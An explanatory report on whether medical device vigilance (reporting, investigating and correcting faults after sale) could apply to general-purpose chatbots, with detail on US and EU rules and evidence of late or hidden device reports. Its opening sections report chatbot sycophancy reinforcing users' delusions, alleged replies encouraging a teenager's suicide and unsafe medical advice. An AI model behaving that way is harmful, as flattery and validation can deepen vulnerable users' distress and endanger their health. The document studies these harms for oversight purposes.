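# Applying Medical Device Vigilance to General-Purpose Chatbots

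## What is device vigilance, and why has it been proposed for chatbots?

Device vigilance is the set of legal duties a manufacturer has when a medical device in use harms someone or nearly does. A medical device is a product, such as a pacemaker, a thermometer or a program that reads X-rays, that its maker sells for a medical purpose. The maker must report serious incidents to a regulator within a legal deadline, investigate them, and correct the product if it was at fault. Vigilance is part of post-market surveillance, which covers all collection and analysis of safety information after a product goes on sale.

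Since 2025, psychiatrists and AI researchers have proposed a similar system for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their proposals followed reports that users had died by suicide, developed delusions or received dangerous medical advice.

### How the duties work

Suppose a man with diabetes injects insulin based on a reading from his home blood-glucose meter, then collapses. Once the maker learns of this and has reason to think the meter may have contributed, it must tell the regulator, without waiting for proof. It then examines the meter and checks whether other owners have complained of the same problem. If it finds a software error that makes the meter read too high in cold rooms, it must fix every meter of that model, including those whose owners have noticed nothing, and warn people in the meantime. The fix may be a software update, which can count as a recall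 even though nobody sends a meter back.

Lawmakers impose these duties because testing before sale is too small and too controlled to find every problem. If a device seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 participants has less than a 10% chance of including even one case (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). Among a million buyers, about 100 would be harmed. Trials also tend to leave out children, pregnant women and people with several illnesses, any of whom may react differently. Participants mostly follow the instructions, but some buyers will leave the meter in a freezing car or lend it to a neighbour.

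The meter can illustrate most of the vocabulary of vigilance. The man's collapse is an *adverse event*, meaning harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The reading may have been right, and he may just have skipped lunch. A meter that reads too high has a *malfunction*, even if it hurts no one. If another owner doubts a strange reading, tests again and puts the syringe down, that is a *near miss*. A *signal* is a pattern that suggests a new or increased risk, such as thirty complaints from cold regions in January when the maker usually receives three. Someone still has to investigate a signal, because a newspaper story about faulty meters could also have led to the complaints.

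A device maker does *passive surveillance* when it waits for owners to call about problems, and *active surveillance* when it looks for problems itself, such as by searching the stored readings of internet-connected meters for implausible jumps. Passive surveillance is cheap, but it cannot measure the rate of harm because the number of calls depends on who notices a problem and bothers to report it.

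### How a chatbot differs from a device

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational product that runs on a language model, which is software trained on enormous quantities of text to produce plausible replies to whatever a user types. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in 2025. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure to gauge how many people might be at risk. If one in a million of those users were harmed each week, that would be 800 people a week.

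A glucose meter has one purpose, and whether device law applies to it depends largely on how its maker describes that purpose. A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, and the same person may use it for chemistry homework and later for consolation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that between 2% and 24% of use involves companionship, emotional support or personal advice, a range so wide that the true share is largely unknown. The paper also points out that companies do not market general-purpose chatbots as medical products, and that the rules for medical software therefore do not apply to them.

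Chatbots also change while they are in use. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues collected 222 answers from Meta's public chatbot in late 2024 for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). Meta replaced the model behind the web page partway through, so 15 answers came from the old version and 207 from the new one. Even without an update, a chatbot's replies usually depend partly on chance, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. An engineer can test a suspect meter on a bench to try to reproduce a fault, but the same attempt with a chatbot may fail even if the fault was real.

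It can also be unclear who a chatbot's manufacturer is. The developer trains the model, and the operator offers the chatbot to the public. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but many operators build their chatbots on another company's model. A family may complain to an operator that cannot alter the model, and the complaint may never reach the developer.

Some of these differences strengthen the case for monitoring a chatbot after release, because they make the familiar gaps in device testing more severe. Dohnány and colleagues argue that no developer can test a chatbot exhaustively, because people can type a practically endless range of things and nobody can tell what a model has learned by inspecting its internals. Safety tests often use short, simulated exchanges, whereas real conversations can run for days. People in psychosis or mania may write in ways that the training data hardly covered,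 so the model's behaviour may be least predictable with some of the users most at risk.

### The harms behind the proposals

Dohnány and colleagues try to explain how a chatbot might strengthen a delusion. Developers tune models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so models drift towards sycophancy, meaning they agree with and flatter the user. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot may affirm it. The user then restates the suspicion more firmly, and that message becomes part of the text that shapes the next reply. The paper's title borrows the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

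To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in either copy increased paranoia in the other. No human took part, though, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot copy to adopt one of six manners, some of which reinforced paranoia. The loop can evidently occur in text, but the researchers' only evidence of how often it occurs in people is press reports and what two of them have seen in their own UK clinics.

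Au Yeung and colleagues, writing a year later, still describe the evidence as press stories, individual case reports and early observational data. In the typical reported case, a person begins with everyday use and gradually develops a fixed belief that they are undergoing a spiritual awakening, that the AI is conscious or divine, or that it loves them back. The cases that reach journalists are the dramatic ones, and nobody has good figures on heavy users who come to no harm. In some cases, the chatbot may have supplied the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway.

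The best-known estimates come from OpenAI, which estimated in 2025 that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung and colleagues convert these shares to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, and note that nobody outside OpenAI has validated its estimates. The estimates count users in apparent distress from any cause, so they measure how many users appear to be at risk but not how often the chatbot makes matters worse.

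Bad medical advice is easier to study, because a doctor can judge an answer without knowing what the patient did next. Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 ordinary health questions and had physicians rate the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The physicians judged 5% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude unsafe, and 13% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama. Only one physician rated each question, and the rates don't describe current chatbots because developers have since replaced those 2024 models. Draelos and colleagues also observed that hardly anyone thinks to look through a patient's chatbot history after a medical catastrophe, so harm from a chatbot's advice may go unreported.

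Some allegations of this kind have reached court anyway. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another, in which a man alleges that the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

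### The Raine case

The case that drew the most public attention to suicide is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed in San Francisco by the lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues, sets out their allegations.

Adam's parents say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about anxiety and then about suicide. They allege that its replies gave him information about methods and encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family. They blame deliberate design choices, including a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner and a tendency to validate whatever he expressed. Fortune (2025) reported a further allegation, directly relevant to vigilance, that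 OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but ChatGPT continued them. The legal claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the complaint quoted selected portions of his chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and noted in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

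The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still produce dangerous replies in between, and a long history of suicidal thoughts does not settle whether those replies made a difference. To judge that, someone with clinical knowledge and no stake in the outcome would have to read the whole record. Device vigilance would have required the maker to investigate and answer to a regulator, whether or not the family sued.

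In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raine suit with 11 others against OpenAI and paused all of them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination and Matthew Raine had opposed it. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By October the coordinated cases had produced no reported verdict or finding of liability, so the allegations about Adam Raine's death remain unproven.

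On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed four more suits that their lawyers expect to join the coordinated proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the states' allegations of help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions, as well as poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes. The designers of a reporting scheme for chatbots would have to decide which of these alleged harms it should cover.

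### From a suggestion to a proposed duty

Dohnány and colleagues borrow from medicine in a paper they first circulated in July 2025 and later revised. They propose a central platform where users, teachers and therapists could report new kinds of harm. Their model is the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and health professionals report suspected side effects of medicines to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). They also want developers to monitor chatbots for risks after release, even those with no clinical purpose. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that build chatbots, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry.

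Au Yeung and colleagues went further in August 2026, proposing that the Yellow Card scheme itself be adapted to take reports of mental health harm from AI and that regulators make surveillance mandatory. They argue that clinicians see the patient but not the model, developers hold the conversation logs but lack clinical training, and regulators can compel action but have no safety signal to act on. Reporting would connect these groups. Clinicians would identify cases, researchers and developers would trace the mechanism and change the model, and regulators would check that the change happened. They also suggest secure conversation logs, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, but concede that these would hold some of the most private material people write.

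Both groups base their arguments mainly on the monitoring of medicines. The Yellow Card scheme also accepts reports about medical devices, and device rules fit chatbots better in some ways. Device makers routinely correct software already in use, whereas a drug company cannot change a tablet after a patient has taken it. Device law also has categories for malfunctions that injured nobody. A reporting channel is only the first of the three duties. Neither paper sets the threshold at which an event becomes reportable, specifies who must investigate when the developer and the operator are different companies, or defines what counts as a completed correction. Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians do not yet share a working definition of the condition they would be reporting.

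Such questions have answers under device law because a device has a stated purpose, a legally responsible maker and a version that somebody can examine. People use a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything, it changes every few months, and several companies may supply it together, so it is unclear whether duties to report, investigate and correct problems can work for it.

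## What must a device maker do once a product is on sale?

Once its product is on sale, a device maker must report, investigate and correct problems, and it may also have to study the product's safety according to a plan. It owes these duties to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, and to the national authority of each country concerned in the European Union. The US reporting rules, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), are known as Part 803 after their place in the Code of Federal Regulations. The EU rules are in the Medical Device Regulation, or *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains how the agency interprets Part 803, but it is not legally binding.

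An invented fault in an infusion pump can show how the duties fit together. These pumps push a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Suppose a company in Minnesota has sold 8,000 pumps of one model in the US and 4,000 in the EU. On Monday 2 March 2026, a nurse in Ohio phones the company's service line to report that she had lowered the rate of a sedative just as a porter unplugged the pump to move the bed. The screen showed the new rate, but the pump kept delivering the drug at the old one. She noticed and clamped the tube, and the patient was not harmed.

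### Reporting in the US

A maker must report to FDA within 30 calendar days of becoming aware of information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same rule applies to a malfunction that would be likely to lead to death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody the first time.

A company becomes aware of an event as soon as any of its employees does. The person who answered the nurse's call counts, even if he has never heard of Part 803 and his manager is away. FDA therefore wants companies to tell all staff, including sales and legal staff, to pass on complaints immediately. A company may first learn of an injury from a lawyer's letter or a journal article.

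Little information is needed to "reasonably suggest" an event. Facts, observations or professional opinions can be enough, and the maker does not have to believe that its device was at fault. The maker can decide not to report if a person qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device played no part. It must then keep the information behind that decision so that an FDA inspector can check it.

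"Caused or contributed" is also broad. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it covers events in which the device may have been a factor, including those that result from poor design, poor labelling or user error. A maker can therefore have to report an event even if the device worked as its engineers intended. If a nurse enters 50 instead of 5.0 because the decimal point is hard to see, and the patient stops breathing, the maker must report it. FDA reasons that such mistakes often point to a problem with the design or the instructions.

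A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A threat to life counts even if it passes quickly.

Nobody was injured in Ohio, so the company has to decide whether the malfunction itself is reportable. FDA presumes that a malfunction that has happened once will happen again, so the company doesn't have to estimate how often. It must report the malfunction if a recurrence would carry a more than remote chance of death or serious injury. A pump that fails to apply a lower dose of sedative easily meets that test. The report is due by 1 April, and the company files it on 27 March.

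The Ohio hospital has no duty to report, because nobody died or suffered a serious injury. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had 10 work days to tell both FDA and the maker. If the patient had been seriously injured, it would have had the same 10 work days to tell the maker, or FDA if it did not know who the maker was. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties, but doctors' offices do not. Importers must also report, while distributors only have to keep records. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

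The maker has five work days to report, instead of 30 days, if it learns that it must act to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health", or if FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. In the first case, the five days start only when the information reaches someone who supervises technical, scientific or regulatory staff, or whose job includes handling adverse events.

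A report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and the maker may deny that it did. FDA may publish the report after removing trade secrets and personal details. A maker that fails to report breaks federal law, and the possible penalties include fines, seizure of its products and criminal prosecution.

### Reporting in the EU

The EU regulation defines a serious incident as one that led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. A near miss can therefore be a serious incident, whereas US law covers the same event under its rule on malfunctions. The maker must report as soon as it finds it reasonably possible that its device caused the incident. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone died or suffered an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and within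 two days if there is a serious public health threat.

A maker has 10 calendar days to report a death in the EU and usually 30 in the US. If the Ohio near miss had happened in France, the report would have been due by 17 March, two weeks before the US deadline.

On Friday 20 March a hospital in Lyon tells the company that a patient connected to the same model received too much sedative and stopped breathing. Doctors revived him. The company has until 30 March to report to the French authority. It does not yet know what went wrong, but *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* allows a maker to send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A maker that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. The company sends a two-page initial report on 24 March. It must also report the Lyon case to FDA by 19 April, because Part 803 covers information from any source about a device that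 the company sells in the US.

EU countries must encourage patients and health professionals to report suspected serious incidents to the national authority, which passes the reports to the maker. If the maker thinks an incident was not serious, or was a known side effect, it must explain why. The authority can reject the explanation and require a full report. So if somebody else has reported an incident, the maker's decision to classify it as minor is not final.

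The EU also requires *trend reports* about problems that are individually too small to report. A maker must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose people to unacceptable risk. The maker must decide in advance what frequency and severity it expects and how it will test for a change.

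Suppose the company expects two false alarms a month per 1,000 pumps, or 24 across all 12,000, and one month it receives 40. If false alarms occur independently, a simple Poisson model gives a probability of about 0.0017 of seeing 40 or more in a month, so chance is a poor explanation. The company would then have to ask whether the alarms matter, because nurses who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. This calculation depends on the company's own forecast. If it had predicted 40 a month from the start, the same data would not have seemed unusual.

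Both systems let makers combine some reports. In the EU, a maker may send periodic summaries of similar incidents if the authorities agree and the maker has found the cause, begun a correction or shown that the incidents are common and well documented. FDA can exempt a maker from individual reports and accept quarterly or annual summaries instead.

### Investigation

Current US regulations make a device manufacturer responsible for investigating each reported event and evaluating its cause (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). The manufacturer must supply any information it already has or could get by contacting the person who reported the event or by testing the device. If information is still missing, it must explain why and describe how it tried to get it.

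FDA expects a "good faith effort", which includes at least one written request for information and should increase with the severity of the event. The company writes to both hospitals and asks for the pumps, their stored event logs and an account of what happened to the patients. The Ohio hospital sends its pump within a week. The Lyon hospital offers its pump too, but switching it on could overwrite part of the log. Under EU law, a maker must inform the authorities before altering a device in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The company tells the French authority what it plans to do and copies the log before switching on the pump.

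On 30 March its engineers reproduce the fault. In 200 attempts on the bench, the pump ignores the new rate 11 times, always when someone presses the key within a fifth of a second of the switch to battery power. At that moment two parts of the software write to the same piece of memory. The engineers then look for the reason nobody found this before sale. The company had tested rate changes and power changes thoroughly, but never together. This search for the cause behind the faulty code is called *root-cause analysis*.

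The company must record all this in a complaint file, including its deliberations about whether each event was reportable. It must keep the file for two years or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and FDA inspectors may read and copy it.

The maker then handles the problem through its quality system, the written procedures by which it designs, builds and corrects its products. New US rules for these systems took effect on 2 February 2026, and FDA replaced its old inspection method the same day. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* explains that the rules incorporate ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device makers, and bring US requirements closer to those of other regulators. The change for makers should be smaller than the new name suggests, because FDA judged the standard substantially similar to its previous rules.

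The standard separates three actions that people often call "the fix". A *correction* deals with the faulty product, so the company gives each pump new software. A *corrective action* removes the cause so that the fault doesn't return. Here, the company changes its test plan so that testers press every key during every change of power. A *preventive action* removes the cause of a fault that has not yet occurred, so the company also checks a syringe pump that uses some of the same code. For corrective action, the maker must find the cause, decide what is needed, act without undue delay, check that the change has not made the device less safe, and later review whether it worked. Device makers usually call the whole process *corrective and preventive action*, or CAPA.

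In the EU, the national authority has a larger role in each investigation. Under Article 89 of the regulation, it must evaluate the risks of every serious incident that a maker reports, if possible together with the maker. It considers how likely the problem is to recur, how easily people would detect it and how many people it could affect. It monitors the maker's investigation and can intervene or start an independent one. The maker must send a final report with its conclusions and any corrective action. The Minnesota company sends its report on 22 June.

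In both systems, however, the first investigator is usually the company that designed the product and would have to pay for a recall. That company also has the best access to the design records and the engineers. Regulators can inspect the files and overrule the company, but they start from evidence that the company has largely assembled.

### Correction and recall

On Wednesday 1 April the company's head of engineering reads the test results and concludes that all 12,000 pumps need new software. She supervises technical staff, so her conclusion starts the five-day reporting period. The US report on the Lyon patient is now due on 8 April instead of 19 April, and the company files it on 6 April. The company must also supplement its earlier report on the Ohio pump by 1 May, because it now knows the cause and has decided on a remedy.

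eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, known as Part 806, requires a US maker to report the correction itself as well. The rule applies when a maker corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk, or to remedy a legal violation that may present one. The report is due within 10 working days of the start of the action, unless the maker has already reported the correction under Part 803. It must describe the events that led to the action, any injuries and the number of devices. It must also list everyone who received them and include a copy of every message about the correction. If a correction doesn't need a report, the maker must keep a record of it and justify not telling FDA.

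In the EU, makers normally have to report earlier. A correction made for safety reasons is called a *field safety corrective action*, and the maker must report it before it begins, except in an emergency. The maker must also send the authority a draft of the *field safety notice*, the letter that will warn users. The notice must explain the fault and the risk clearly, "without understating the level of risk", tell users what to do, and be available to the public. A maker that starts a correction only in the US must still report it in the EU if it sells the same device there, unless the reason for the correction is limited to the devices sold in the US.

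The company sends its plan and draft notice to the EU authorities on 2 April. On 7 April it warns hospitals in both markets not to change the rate within ten seconds of unplugging the pump. That warning starts the correction under US law, so the Part 806 report is due by 21 April.

In US usage this correction is already a recall, and FDA sorts recalls into three classes by danger:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death.
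- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product is unlikely to cause any harm.

FDA puts the pump recall in Class I, the most serious class of recall, because the fault nearly killed the patient in Lyon. Device classes are numbered the other way, with Class I the least risky.

Most recalls are voluntary, in the sense that the maker starts them. If a maker refuses, section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows FDA to order it to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals to stop using it. FDA must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. After giving the maker a chance to be heard, FDA can change the order to require a recall.

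EU authorities have broader power and less discretion. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an authority that finds an unacceptable risk to health must require the maker to correct it within a set period. The authority can restrict sales, withdraw the device from the market or order a recall. If the maker does too little, the authority must act itself. Other EU countries must then take corresponding measures unless one of them or the European Commission objects within two months.

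The company finishes its new software on 15 June. It repeats the bench test 200 times and sees no failure. If the pump still failed in 5.5% of attempts, the chance of 200 runs without a failure would be about 1 in 80,000 (0.945^200 ≈ 0.000012). Technicians install the update in 11,940 pumps by 31 August and confirm that hospitals have scrapped the other 60.

On 11 May, a hospital in Texas reports the same fault in a pump that still has the old software. Nobody is hurt, and FDA already knows about the problem, but the company must still report the event by 10 June. Once a malfunction has contributed to a serious injury, FDA presumes that it could do so again. The presumption lasts until two years pass without another death or serious injury from the malfunction, or the maker has good data showing that the risk is remote.

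Passing a bench test does not prove that the update works in hospitals, so the company collects event logs from 500 updated pumps for 90 days, starting on 1 September. It finds no case of a pump ignoring a rate change, and closes the corrective action on 30 November 2026, almost nine months after the nurse's call.

### Planned surveillance

All these steps began with a nurse's phone call. Regulators can also require a company to look for problems that nobody has reported, but the US and the EU use this power differently.

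In the US, FDA can order such a study for a particular moderate- or high-risk device under section 522 of the same Act if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It can also order one if such a device is expected to be used heavily in children, is implanted for more than a year, or supports life outside a hospital or similar facility. The maker has 30 days to submit a plan and must begin the study within 15 months of the order. Most such studies can last up to three years, or longer if the maker agrees. FDA might order one for the infusion pump if patients used it at home for a drug that kept them alive, because fewer trained people would be there to notice a fault.

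The EU requires every device maker to have a post-market surveillance system based on a written plan, with more work for riskier devices. If the system reveals a need for preventive or corrective action, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* requires the maker to act and inform the authorities. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker must also write a *periodic safety update report*, which summarises the data and reassesses benefits and risks. The report is due at least every year for the two highest risk classes, IIb and III, and at least every two years for Class IIa. The infusion pump is in Class IIb. Its maker gives the report to the *notified body*, the independent organisation that certifies the device, and to the authorities if they ask. For Class III devices and implants, the notified body must review each report and add its evaluation.

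A planned study can find problems that nobody reports. If a pump delivers 4% too little of an antibiotic, the patient recovers more slowly and nobody blames the pump. A maker that compares recorded doses with prescriptions may notice the shortfall. But the questions the company chooses limit what a study can find, and a search for under-dosing would probably not have found the fault that the nurse in Ohio saw.

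### The proposed EU revision

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. The proposal responds to uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The proposal was still not law when the European Parliament's health committee published its draft report on 1 July 2026 (MedTech Europe, *MedTech Monthly July 2026*, 2026). The deadlines above come from the existing regulation.

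The proposal would give makers 30 days instead of 15 to report less critical serious incidents, as Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) explains. If the Ohio near miss had happened in France under the longer deadline, the report would have been due on 1 April, the same day as in the US. Makers of Class IIb and III devices would update their periodic safety report after the first year and then every two years, or sooner after a significant change. Makers of Class IIa devices would update theirs only when necessary.

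Makers could also agree on certain changes with their notified body in advance and then make them without notifying it first, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. That could speed up software corrections. The longer reporting deadline could slow warnings, however, because an authority might hear about a near miss two weeks later and have less time to connect it with a similar one elsewhere.

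### Duties and deadlines

The periods below are in calendar days unless the table gives work days.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: report a death or serious injury | Device may have caused or contributed to it | 30 days | FDA |
| US: report a malfunction | Recurrence likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 days | FDA |
| US: urgent report | Action needed to prevent substantial public harm, or FDA's written request | 5 work days | FDA |
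| US: hospital's report | Death or serious injury | 10 work days | Maker; also FDA for a death |
| US: supplement a report | New required information | 30 days | FDA |
| US: report a correction or removal | Action to reduce a health risk | 10 work days from its start | FDA |
| US: section 522 surveillance | FDA's order | Plan in 30 days, start in 15 months | FDA |
| EU: report a serious incident | Causal link reasonably possible | 15 days | Authority where it occurred |
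| EU: report a death or unanticipated serious deterioration | Suspected causal link | 10 days | Authority where it occurred |
| EU: report a serious public health threat | Awareness of the threat | 2 days | National authority |
| EU: trend report | Significant rise in lesser incidents | None fixed | Authorities where they occurred |
| EU: final investigation report | End of the investigation | None fixed | National authority |
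| EU: report a field safety corrective action | Decision to correct or remove | Before it starts, unless urgent | National authorities; notice to users |
| EU: periodic safety report | Class IIa, IIb or III device on sale | Every 1 or 2 years, by class | Notified body; authorities by class or on request |

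## How well has device vigilance worked?

Device vigilance has led to warnings and recalls of dangerous products, but some dangerous products stayed in use for years after the first complaints. The US record is the easiest to study because FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Device makers file more than 95% of those reports (Schneider 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

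In March 2026 FDA launched a combined database for all the products it regulates and scheduled it to replace MAUDE that May. The launch did not change what manufacturers must submit (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026), so faults in the reports themselves will carry over.

### Late reports

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, tested how often makers meet the 30-day deadline. For each of the 4,432,548 initial reports that makers sent to FDA between September 2019 and December 2022, they counted the days between when the maker said it had learned of the event and when FDA received the report.

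Makers filed 71% of the reports on time. They filed 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or impossible dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, but that includes the 685,094 with missing or impossible dates. Only 600,497 were demonstrably late, or 16% of the reports with usable dates. Of these late reports, 1,004 concerned deaths.

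Three of the 3,028 makers sent 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Large companies file more reports of every kind, so their size may explain part of this. Reports on riskier devices were late more often. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on Class III devices, the riskiest class, were late, compared with 6.9% of those on Class I devices.

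Late reports often arrived in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 of them, or 7%. Its maker had reported steadily and on time, then filed all the late reports in the month it issued a recall. Someone watching the monthly count for a warning sign would have seen one only after the recall had begun.

The researchers could not tell why makers reported late. Some may have withheld bad news, and others may have been checking the facts, although the US rules do not excuse delays for checking. The researchers also had to rely on the makers' own dates, so a company that logged a complaint months after it arrived would appear to have reported on time. They did not measure how many patients the delays harmed.

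### Deaths in the wrong category

The person who files a report classifies the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. The choice matters because death is the only category in which FDA routinely reviews every report, according to *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021).

Researchers used a language-processing program to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". The program found 290,141 reports, and reporters had classified 52.1% of them as deaths. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the others and estimated that the patient had died in 23% of them. That amounts to about 31,552 deaths filed under other categories, or 17% of all the deaths in the reports that the program found.

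FDA responded that a word such as "death" in a report does not automatically make the event a reportable death, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). This objection is fair, because if a patient dies of cancer a week after a thermometer breaks, the maker can properly report a malfunction. But makers must use the death category when the cause of death is unknown, and many short reports leave the cause unclear. The 31,552 figure is therefore better read as a count of reports that deserved a second look than as a count of deaths that devices caused.

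### Events that nobody reports

A database search cannot find an event that nobody reported, so evidence of under-reporting has to come from other sources, such as inspections. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for members of Congress, describes a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia. In 2023 an FDA investigator visited the maker and learned that the blanket had overheated and burned people's skin. The maker had not reported the burns and lacked proper procedures for doing so. It began a recall in December 2024.

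Surveys of hospital staff suggest that many events are never reported to a manufacturer or regulator. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled studies of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, and the two percentages come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

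Some staff do not know where to report. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* surveyed intensive-care nurses at a teaching hospital in Saudi Arabia. More than 66% had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system. A better reporting system can help. *Establishment of a medical device adverse event management system for hospitals* describes another hospital, where reports rose from five in 2010 to 30 in 2012, after it introduced a management system and an electronic form. Much of the increase probably came from better reporting rather than more dangerous devices.

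Nobody knows what share of adverse device events goes unreported. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an Australian estimate that people officially report only about 0.5% of them. Germany recorded about 17 device-related deaths a year from 2005 to 2015. If those were only 0.5% of the deaths that occurred, the true figure would have exceeded 3,000 a year. According to the paper, this is probably too high, because people report deaths more often than lesser harm. Even so, a range of 17 to 3,000 deaths a year is too wide to guide a regulator.

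### Reports that the public could not see

From 1999 to 2019 FDA ran a programme called alternative summary reporting, in which makers sent quarterly spreadsheets of common problems instead of individual reports. FDA kept these in an internal collection, not in MAUDE. In March 2019 KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents involving about 100 kinds of device had gone into this collection since 2016.

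The FDA ended the programme and released the old reports on 21 June 2019, according to MD+DI (2019). ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* gives a total of more than six million reports from over 100 manufacturers. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million after removing duplicate report numbers. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million, dental implants for 2.1 million and breast implants for nearly half a million.

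Most reports about surgical staplers were missing from MAUDE, the public database. Staplers cut and seal tissue during an operation, and a patient can bleed badly if the staples fail to close. MAUDE held only 84 reports of harm from staplers, while FDA acknowledged that it had received nearly 10,000 through the summary programme. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have had good reason to think such failures were rare. After the first exposé, an FDA advisory panel recommended moving staplers to a higher risk class.

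FDA defended the summaries by saying that they covered well-understood problems and freed its staff to look for new ones. It also noted that about 10% of Americans have diabetes and most of them use a glucose meter several times a day, so millions of reports are to be expected. These are reasons to accept summaries, but not to keep them from doctors and patients.

The programme also received reports it was meant to exclude. The only deaths it was meant to cover were certain cardiac arrests in people with older heart valves. KFF Health News found 176 deaths in the data, 59 of them ineligible. Only eight of those 59 appeared to have been revised in later summaries. FDA said that some were errors and that it had withdrawn exemptions from some makers that kept sending ineligible events.

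A successor programme lets makers summarise malfunctions for more than 5,600 device types, or 87% of all types. These summaries appear in MAUDE, but one entry can stand for many events, so counting entries gives the wrong total.

### The Philips breathing machines

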